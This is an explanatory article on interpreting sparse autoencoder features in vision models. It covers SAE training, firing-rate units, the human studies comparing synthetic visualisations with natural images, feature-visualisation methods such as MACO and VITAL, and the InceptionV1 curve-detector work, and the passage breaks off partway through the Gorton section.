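# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features in vision models: synthetic visualisations, natural images, heatmaps and firing statistics

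## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and the four kinds of evidence about it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. In computer vision, the larger network is usually an image classifier or a general-purpose image encoder. The SAE rewrites each of the larger network's activation vectors as a sum of a few items from a learned list of thousands, and each item on that list is an SAE feature. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to, if it responds to any one thing.

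People interpret a feature using four kinds of evidence: synthetic images that activate it, the real images that activate it most, maps of where in an image it fires, and counts of how often and how strongly it fires. Each kind gives different information about the feature, and they sometimes support different interpretations.

### From an image to activation vectors

A vision model processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a set of vectors, or lists of numbers. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014, arranges these vectors in a grid. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer below, and each filter produces one number at every position. If a layer has 500 filters, each grid position holds a vector of 500 numbers. A "neuron" here usually means one filter, together with all the numbers it produces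 across the grid. Deeper layers have coarser grids, and each position in them depends on a larger part of the image.

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each square into a vector called a patch token. It also has a class token, which belongs to no square and serves as a summary of the whole image. The model's layers mix information between tokens through an operation called attention. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used a version of CLIP, OpenAI's model that matches images with captions. In that version, an image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens plus one class token, each with 768 numbers. Some transformers also have register tokens, which have no place in the image and can hold information about the scene as a whole. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied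 a version of DINOv2 with four registers. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without labels. In the version studied, an image becomes 261 vectors: 256 patch tokens, four register tokens and the class token.

Researchers can train an SAE on all of these tokens or only some. Lim and colleagues trained theirs on the patch and class tokens together, while Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used only patch vectors in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. This choice determines what evidence is available later, because a class token has no position and so there is no direct way to map where a class-token feature fires.

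### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a model's neurons directly, without an autoencoder, is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires for several unrelated things. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared the top images for some of CLIP's neurons with the top images for some SAE features. Each neuron's images mixed subjects, while each feature's images shared one attribute, such as blond hair or writing in the picture. They chose features that suited particular tasks, so the comparison shows that clean features exist but not how common they are.

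The standard explanation is superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network has to represent many thousands of things and only a few appear in any one place, it can give each its own nearly perpendicular direction, with some interference between them. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it appears to respond to unrelated things.

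On this account, we should look for the directions, and an SAE is a method for finding them. The account is still a hypothesis. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can be large and sparse, with nearly perpendicular directions, without those directions matching any human concept. These properties may be necessary for a match, but they don't guarantee one.

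### The autoencoder itself

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version, which they applied to language models, as two equations. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

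$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code is much longer than the vector it describes. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) maps patch vectors of 768 numbers to 8,192 features, and Lim and colleagues used 49,152 features for vectors of the same length.

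The $k$-th number in the code, $z_k$, is the activation of feature $k$. The $k$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which I-th-column notation usually shortens to $w_k$, is that feature's decoder direction. Written out, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k z_k\, w_k ,$$

so raising $z_k$ by 2 moves the reconstruction by exactly $2w_k$ and leaves every other feature's contribution alone. That is why experimenters can intervene on a single feature so easily.

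With a code this long, good reconstruction is easy and proves little. What makes the features worth looking at is a pressure to use few of them at a time. The usual training loss adds a penalty on the size of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse. When Joseph and colleagues cut $\lambda$ tenfold for one early layer of CLIP, the share of variance that the SAE reproduced rose from 89% to 99%, and the average number of active features per token rose from about 57 to about 598. Stevens and colleagues also rescale every decoder column to length one after each training step. Otherwise, training could shrink all the activations and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower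 the penalty without making the codes sparser.

L0 is the average number of features active on one input. It is the quantity people care about, but as a count it provides no useful gradient for training. Stevens and colleagues therefore train with an L1 penalty and use L0 to choose between finished SAEs. TopK, which Gao and colleagues favour, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly and avoids a side effect of L1, which shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Fel and colleagues use a close relative of TopK with 32,000 features and eight active per token.

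A feature that never fires is called dead, though practice differs on how long it must be inactive to count. Gao and colleagues use a threshold of 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a feature can be dead. Its value before the ReLU may be negative for every input, or, in a TopK SAE, it may be positive but never rank among the top $k$. Either way, its encoder weights get no gradient from the ordinary loss, so the feature tends to stay dead. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs of identical design on many models and found death rates from under 5% to over 95%. For many of the vision models, even the best settings left most features dead. Subtracting the average activation vector before training removed the main cause they had identified. Because some features may be dead, the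 stated size of a dictionary is only an upper limit on the number of features to interpret.

### The four kinds of evidence

Synthetic visualisation is a search for an image of any kind that activates the feature as strongly as possible. An optimiser usually starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase $z_k$. The advantage is that the search isn't limited to a collection of photographs. But the resulting image may look nothing like the model's inputs in normal use, and Stevens and colleagues object that such images can be unrealistic or misleading.

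To find what activates a feature in real data, a researcher runs a probe dataset through the model and sorts the images (or patches) by the feature's activation. The highest-ranked are the top natural activators. The ranking depends on the dataset and, for images, on how each image is scored, because a patch-level SAE gives 196 activations per image, which must be combined into one score. Lim and colleagues average over the patches. Chiaburu and colleagues average for one purpose and take the maximum for others. Suppose one image has a single patch at 9 and zeros elsewhere, and another has every patch at 1. The maximum ranks the first image higher, 9 to 1, while the average ranks the second higher, 1 to about 0.05.

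A gallery of top images also contains only inputs on which the feature fires, so it can't show that an explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" fits every top example but is too broad, because the feature doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. Similarly, twenty photographs of red cars would fit "cars", "red things" and "red cars" equally well.

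An activation heatmap shows where in an image a feature fires. It overlays the feature's activation at each position on the image, giving a 14 × 14 grid of values in the CLIP model above. A causal heatmap looks similar but shows how much the feature's activation changes when a researcher masks different parts of the image.

The last kind of evidence is statistics on how often and how strongly the feature fires. The firing rate $r_k$ is the share of inputs with $z_k > 0$, and the conditional mean activation is the average of $z_k$ over those inputs. Lim and colleagues add label entropy, which measures how widely the activation spreads over the dataset's class labels. These statistics take little compute, even for a whole dictionary, and are useful for choosing which features to examine. On their own, they are weak evidence of what a feature means. For instance, Lim and colleagues read a high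 firing rate as a sign of either a common concept or uninterpretable noise.

The firing rates of all features add up to L0, provided that both are measured on the same kind of input. In the dictionary of Fel and colleagues, eight of 32,000 features are active per token, so the average feature fires on 0.025% of tokens.

### Firing rates need a unit

Take a probe dataset of 1,000 images with 196 patches each, and a feature that fires on 20 of the images, in 10 patches each time. Per image, its firing rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. Per patch it is 200/196,000, or about 0.1%. Both figures are right, and they differ by a factor of nearly twenty. In general

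$$r_{\text{patch}} = r_{\text{image}} \times \frac{\text{average number of firing patches in an image where the feature fires}}{\text{patches per image}} ,$$

and the fraction on the right varies from feature to feature. A second feature that fires in a single patch of 200 different images has the same per-patch rate as the first, and a per-image rate ten times higher. No fixed conversion factor exists.

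Average strength also depends on whether the researcher takes it over patches or images. If the first feature's activation is 3 in each patch where it fires, its conditional mean over patches is 3. If the researcher first averages the activations in each image over all 196 patches, the conditional mean over images is about 0.15.

Published firing rates are measured per image or per token position. Lim and colleagues count images, as does *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), a study of a network that spots manipulated pictures. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) counts token positions and reports one feature that is active at 159 out of 500,000, or 0.03%. That rate can't be meaningfully compared with a per-image rate unless we know how many positions the feature typically occupies in one input.

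Whether firing is counted by image or by patch also affects cutoffs. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) sets aside as dense any feature that is active on more than 0.1% of images. That is a strict limit, roughly the share of a single class in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first feature in the example is active on 2% of images, twenty times the limit. If the same 0.1% limit applied to patches, the feature would be right at it.

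L0 can mislead in the same way. For one SAE on CLIP, Joseph and colleagues list an L0 of 57.31 per token, 2,862.89 per image and 3.39 for the class token. The per-image figure is roughly the sum over the 50 tokens that this CLIP model makes from an image, not a count of different features. For some of their other SAEs it passes 90,000, although the dictionary has only 49,152 features, so the sum must count a feature again at every token where it fires.

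### Firing together and causing

Suppose a feature's top images all show ducks on ponds, and its heatmaps cover the water. The feature might respond to water, ripples or the colour, but it might also respond to the duck. Attention has mixed information between patches by the time the SAE reads them, so the vector at a patch of water can carry information about the bird next to it. Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that fire on the patches around an animal and stop firing when the animal is masked out. When two properties always occur together, even a heatmap in the right place can't show which one the feature responds to. Gu and colleagues show two features with nearly identical top images and regions, one tied to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density.

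Top images, heatmaps and firing statistics all record what accompanies a feature's firing. Synthetic visualisation changes the input, so it identifies something that makes the feature fire, but something else may drive the feature in photographs. To find out, a researcher has to change a photograph and measure how the feature responds. Changing the feature inside the model and measuring the output tests the effects of firing instead. The two experiments can give different answers. When Joseph and colleagues forced up the activations of 12,000 features in a late layer of CLIP, only 1,322 passed their threshold for steering the model's output, but the other features may still have had definite causes in the image.

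## Experiments on single neurons: synthetic against natural images

Direct comparisons of synthetic visualisations with natural images date from before 2025 and began before SAEs became a common tool for vision models. They used individual neurons and channels, so they are evidence about SAE features only by analogy. A channel is one convolutional filter, and these studies score it by its average output over the spatial grid.

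The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert made this argument in 2017, when they published the visualisation method that most later experiments used. They wrote, "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations" (quoted in Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *Don't trust your eyes*). Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to dog eyes. Its top photographs may all show whole faces, but an optimiser that starts from noise adds the rest of the face only if doing so raises the activation.

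Unrestricted optimisation tends to produce noisy images that people can't interpret. Practical methods therefore add constraints that favour smoother or more natural-looking images, but some of what we see in the result may come from the constraints rather than the neuron.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well synthetic and natural images help people predict a channel's response. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The references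 were either synthetic images from the Olah method or photographs from ImageNet, and a control condition had no references.

Borowski and colleagues intended the natural images as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references, 92% with natural ones, and close to chance without references. Participants were also more confident with natural images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

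In the same set-up, the second experiment's 23 participants reached 72% accuracy with synthetic references and 91% with natural ones. The natural result was close to that of the first experiment, but the synthetic one was ten points lower, so the direction of the gap is much better established than its size. With only one strongly activating reference, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for natural images. Using the full set instead added 18 points for natural images but only 8 for synthetic ones.

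Participants who knew about convolutional networks or feature visualisation did no better overall than lay participants, and both groups did better with photographs, so lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the gap. An unlucky choice of channels doesn't explain it either. Using channels that Olah and his co-authors had picked out as particularly interpretable raised accuracy only slightly, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and participants still did better with photographs. Their ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images were varied widely, and a few called the images exhausting to understand.

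Natural references may have an unfair advantage, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people who interpret a network mainly want to know how it responds to natural inputs. This is a good reply if the goal is to predict activations, but it doesn't address the argument about causes. Suppose a channel responds to dog eyes, and its top photographs all show dog faces. A participant who wrongly concludes that it responds to whole faces will still choose a dog over a bridge. High accuracy in this task shows that people can recognise the right sort of photograph, but they may be wrong about which part of it matters.

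The test photographs also came from the two extremes of each channel's activation range, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure people's best possible performance. Two photographs with similar activations would presumably be harder to tell apart, and the experiment did not measure how the two kinds of reference compare on such pairs.

The channels that people found difficult tended to have varied reference images, or features that matched no human concept. Polysemantic neurons would produce varied images, and researchers train SAEs partly to avoid polysemanticity. SAE features may therefore be easier to predict from either kind of image, so the gap between synthetic and natural images may not be the same size for them. Researchers have since used the two-image task on SAE features.

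### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a second task to test the causal argument. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel, made two copies, and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible, while someone who knows only that it responds to something about dogs has less basis for choosing.

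The experiment again used InceptionV1, with channels from nine layers and 323 online participants. Each participant saw only one type of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine top photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs with everything blurred except one important patch
- no references.

Accuracy was 67% with synthetic references, between 66% and 67% with the other three types of reference, and 60% with none. Accuracy without references was significantly lower than in every other condition, but synthetic images had no significant advantage over photographs. The two first authors also did the trials and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores.

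People can do better than chance without references because the photograph contains clues. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with the main object least covered is correct about 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy in which the square covers the less varied region. Neither rule uses any information about the channel, yet people given references of any kind scored only about four points higher.

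Synthetic images conveyed something about causes, but no more than photographs did. Photographs also lost the lead they had in the first task. Perhaps part of that lead came from things that merely accompany the feature, which help people choose between two different photographs but are less useful for choosing between two copies of the same one. The second task may also not be sensitive enough to separate the conditions, since even the best references raised accuracy by only seven points. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it couldn't cover exactly the part of the image that mattered. Accuracy also depended heavily on the channel. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but on most channels they were close to chance or just above it.

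The blurred photographs helped participants no more than ordinary photographs, even though they show where to look, as a heatmap does on a top natural activator. The mixture of synthetic and natural images didn't help more either, although researchers often look at the two together and each might supply what the other lacks. Participants who saw only synthetic images also agreed relatively little with one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more familiar with photographs and so use the information in them more consistently.

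### How a network processes synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues compared the two kinds of image without asking people to interpret them. They argue that if a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, the network should process that image much as it processes photographs of cats. They tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class, so we know what it should respond to.

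They chose ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each with the Olah method. They then ran these images and photographs through the network and recorded the activations at every layer. For each pair of images, they ranked the activations in a layer and computed the correlation between the two rankings. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{syn}}$ the average between synthetic images and photographs of the same class. The normalised similarity at each layer is

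$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}} .$$

A score of 1 means that a synthetic image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles them only as much as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Low scores in the earliest layers might be harmless, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a useful visualisation could have unusual colours. But the low scores continue into the middle of the network, where we expect a good picture of a cat to share some features with real cats.

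Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the synthetic images score badly simply because they are unlike the network's training data. They repeated the comparison with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has newly collected images of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO, whose objects belong to none of those classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class in either dataset were still much more alike inside the network than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of its class. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the synthetic images' low scores.

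A synthetic image could score 0 and still have some real likeness to its class, because photographs of different classes share properties common to all photographs, which a synthetic image may lack. The extra collections don't rule this out, because they consist of photographs too. The test also covered only class units in one network, so the result may differ for channels in the middle of a network, which are closer to what most SAEs describe.

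Passing the test wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. The natural images that activate a unit most pass automatically, and they can mislead in the same way.

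### What extreme examples can't guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what an observer could conclude from a perfect visualisation. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that maps an image to an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation method returns the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with both activation values. The observer then uses these to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

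The trivial prediction, guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, if $f$ could be any neural network, no rule for reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. For every unit and every rule, there is a possible unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

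A simplified version of the proof uses a single number between 0 and 1 as the input. Suppose the visualisation shows an activation of 0 at input 0.2 and 1 at input 0.8. One function with this visualisation stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at 0.8. Another starts rising at 0.2, reaches 1 at 0.5, and stays there. At 0.5, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the observer can't tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions.

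Both functions are piecewise linear and never decrease, so knowing that $f$ has either property wouldn't help. Knowing that $f$ is a neural network trained to minimise its average error wouldn't help either. A limit on how quickly $f$ can change helps only if the limit is known and small. The guarantee exists for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number, but a unit in an image classifier is neither.

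The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a misleading counterpart exists for each unit, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether trained networks contain many of them. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. A person's way of reading synthetic images can happen to suit a particular unit, but the person has no known way to check this in advance.

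If simple functions are easier to read from their extremes, then people should find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using human scores from a later study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. Starting from each unit's top photographs, they optimised the image further and measured how sharply the direction of optimisation turned at each step. Units with smaller turns at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no significant relationship with the scores. Geirhos and colleagues treat these results as preliminary evidence.

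Geirhos and colleagues also concede that the impossibility argument applies to top natural activators. Two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images; the reasons come from the experiments with people and the layer-by-layer comparison. Someone can also alter a network to make one kind of evidence misleading while leaving another unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence, such as natural examples.

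### Visualisations that stay closer to natural images

These results all concern the Olah method. Newer methods, such as MACO, produce images that are easier to read. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They found that the Olah method's visualisations of a vision transformer's classes had much more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs do.

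MACO prevents this by describing the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images, $r$, and optimises only the phases, $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad \varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tau(x))\big] .$$

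Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the activation we want to raise. Averaging over random changes $\tau$, which crop the image and add noise, keeps the result from depending on a fragile arrangement of pixels. The method leaves the phases free because people recognise objects mostly from phase. It can also target a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron, as an SAE feature requires.

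In a study with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues used the covered-square task on the output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People did significantly better with MACO images than with images from the Olah method, which had no significant advantage over showing no visualisation. This is good evidence that MACO is an improvement, and it suggests that part of the earlier poor performance was specific to the older method. But the study had no condition with natural reference images, so it can't show whether MACO images help people as much as photographs do.

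Making an image look more natural can also make it activate its target less strongly. Fel and colleagues tested this on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, by removing parts of their procedure one at a time. Without the random crops and noise, the target class's score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less natural by both of their automated measures. They also warn that a visualisation may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal that a network relies on something spurious. If so, a constraint that makes the image more natural could remove the evidence of that reliance.

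For a neuron inside the network, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) first collects the patches of training images that activate it most. Instead of maximising the neuron's activation, it then adjusts a synthetic image until the image's activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the patches. To compare two distributions, it sorts the activations of each channel and reduces the squared difference between values of equal rank. This discourages the repeated patterns common in older visualisations, because twenty copies of an eye would produce too many high activations.

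Matching the patches can also copy things that often appear alongside the feature. If a neuron responds to birds' beaks and most of its top patches include grass, the synthetic image could include grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each earlier activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron's response. How well this removes the grass depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

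Fifty-eight people evaluated VITAL in three tasks. They rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image for an inner neuron matched that neuron's top patches, and described an image in their own words without being told the class. VITAL did best in all three. In the last task, the median similarity between the descriptions and the true class names was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. This is fairly strong evidence that people can recognise what a VITAL image depicts.

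The result for inner neurons is weaker evidence that the images are correct. VITAL builds its image to resemble the top patches inside the network, and participants then rated how well it resembled them. A high rating shows that the method achieved its aim, but the synthetic image and the patches are not independent evidence. If the patches all share a misleading background that the weighting fails to remove, the synthetic image will seem to confirm it. The layer-by-layer check of Geirhos and colleagues would have a similar problem, because VITAL optimises something close to what that check measures.

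These newer methods make synthetic images more readable, but they don't overturn the result of Borowski and colleagues, because neither the MACO study nor the three VITAL tasks compared them with natural images. A neuron's top photographs therefore remain the better-supported choice for predicting how it responds to other photographs. For identifying which part of a photograph causes the response, Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant difference between photographs and images from the Olah method, and MACO is a promising candidate to improve on both.

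## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: synthetic visualisations checked against natural and drawn images

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1 and interpreted the features using synthetic visualisations, photographs and drawn curves. Curve detectors suit this comparison because other researchers had already studied the network's curve-detecting neurons closely, and because a program can draw a curve at any angle and radius. Gorton made the synthetic images with the same kind of optimisation used to visualise neurons, with the SAE's encoder added as a last step.

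### Optimising an image for an SAE feature

Let $a(x)$ be the activation vector that an image $x$ produces in the layer that the SAE reads. For a single feature $k$, the SAE's encoder equation becomes

$$z_k(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_k \cdot (a(x) - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_k\big),$$

where $e_k$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $b_k$ is its offset. The optimiser starts from noise and repeats a small step that increases this number:

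$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial z_k(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient gives how $z_k$ changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same update for ordinary neurons and points out that it finds only a local maximum. Different starting images can therefore produce different pictures of the same feature.

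The gradient has to pass back through the encoder and then through the network. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of effects of each pixel on each entry of $a(x)$, then

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} J(x)^{\top} e_k & \text{if the feature is active} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

A feature that fires on one patch in a thousand will probably be inactive on the starting noise. Its gradient after the ReLU is then zero, so the image never changes. One remedy is to optimise the value before the ReLU, which has a gradient whether or not the feature is active.

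The decoder direction doesn't appear in this equation, so a synthetic visualisation shows what activates a feature, not what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training doesn't force the encoder weights and the decoder direction to match, so an image optimised along the decoder direction could look different.

In a convolutional network, the feature has a separate activation at every position in the grid. We can optimise the activation at one position or the total over the grid. Optimising the total favours images that repeat the pattern. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used the total for most of its images of neurons.

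### What each constraint does to the picture

Olah and colleagues found that, without constraints, the image fills with high-frequency patterns that the network responds to strongly but that don't occur in photographs. If the optimisation runs for long enough, some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear, but the noise still dominates. The patterns seem to arise partly because many layers move their filters several pixels at a time or pool neighbouring values. Some pixels then affect more outputs than others, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

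Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, gives a full recipe for SAE features. It subtracts two penalties from the feature's activation:

$$\max_x \;\; z_k(x) - \lambda_{L2}\lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{p}\sqrt{d_{\downarrow}(p)^2 + d_{\rightarrow}(p)^2}$$

The first penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, which stops those values from becoming extreme. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel $p$ in each colour channel, $d_{\downarrow}(p)$ is the difference from the pixel below and $d_{\rightarrow}(p)$ is the difference from the pixel to the right.

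For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the jumps between neighbours. A row of 100 pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 99, while a row of fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s has a total variation of 1. The sum of squares is 50 for both rows, so the first penalty is the same for each, but the second removes the fine stripes and keeps the single edge. It would also remove real fine detail, such as fur or gravel, and Olah and colleagues warn that such penalties discourage genuine edges along with the noise. A heavy total variation penalty could therefore produce a smooth, misleading picture of a feature that responds to texture.

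Random transformations also suppress the noise. At every step, Flovik's procedure pads the image with 16 pixels of grey, shifts, rescales and rotates it by small random amounts, and crops it to 224 × 224 pixels before running it through the network and the encoder. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's filters loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel or two, while a curve keeps its shape. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and scale changes of up to 5%, and ran 2,560 steps for each image.

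The result also depends on how the image is represented during optimisation. The optimiser can adjust pixels directly, or it can adjust the strengths of a set of waves that add up to the image. Olah and colleagues used waves, scaled so that each step changes broad shapes more than fine detail, and also removed the usual correlations between colours. This leaves the peaks of the objective where they were, but the search takes a different route and may end at a different peak. The images seemed much better and developed faster, but Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

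A stronger option is to generate the picture with a generative model trained on real images, optimising only the model's input. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generative model. Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to photographs from a dataset. Images closer to the photograph end are more realistic but more likely to include things that merely accompany the feature.

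A single optimised image may show only part of what a neuron responds to, whatever the settings. For one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, the image had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, adding a term to the objective that made them differ. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had a fur-like texture. Photographs, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to this texture. But the extra term can also introduce details unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes, so the varied images still need checking against photographs.

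### What researchers already knew about the curve neurons

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Images optimised to activate these neurons always showed curves, even when the optimisation included a term that favoured varied images. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the neurons don't respond equally to several unrelated things. But they noted that a neuron could still respond more weakly to something else, which an image optimised for maximum activation wouldn't reveal.

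They therefore examined photographs at every activation level of neuron 379, which fires in about 11% of cases. The photographs with the strongest activations contain curves like the one in the synthetic image. Those with weaker activations contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. When the value before the ReLU is near zero, most images have straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values occur for curves facing a very different way.

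Many of the photographs that activate neuron 379 most strongly are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues traced the activation back to neurons in the previous layer, visualised the ones that contributed, and found that the contributions followed the curved outlines. Both the tracing and the synthetic images suggested that the neuron was responding to the curves rather than to clocks.

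Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve". The activations separated these groups well, but strong activations are rare, so most of the neuron's firing is weak. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output, less than a gallery of top images would suggest. They attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, and the tracing did show faint curves in many of the photographs labelled "unrelated".

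Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of varying orientation and radius, because photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them. The drawings that activated a neuron most strongly took it up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on the dataset, and they resembled its synthetic visualisation in angle and curvature. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

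The researchers also used drawings to test a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. Sharp angles activated the neurons most where they came closest to the preferred curve, and the maximum response rose as the angles were rounded off. Photographs that isolate this difference so cleanly would be hard to find. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

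A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, in this case orientation. The ten neurons' tuning curves cover most of the circle but leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons in the layer, called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two very different orientations and partly fill the gaps. Detecting curves at the missing orientations is presumably useful to the network too, so Gorton could use SAEs to look specifically for features that respond to them.

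### Photographs from ten levels of activation

Gorton trained a separate SAE on each of five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as long as the activation vectors. The training data came from ten grid positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled strongly activated positions more often to save compute.

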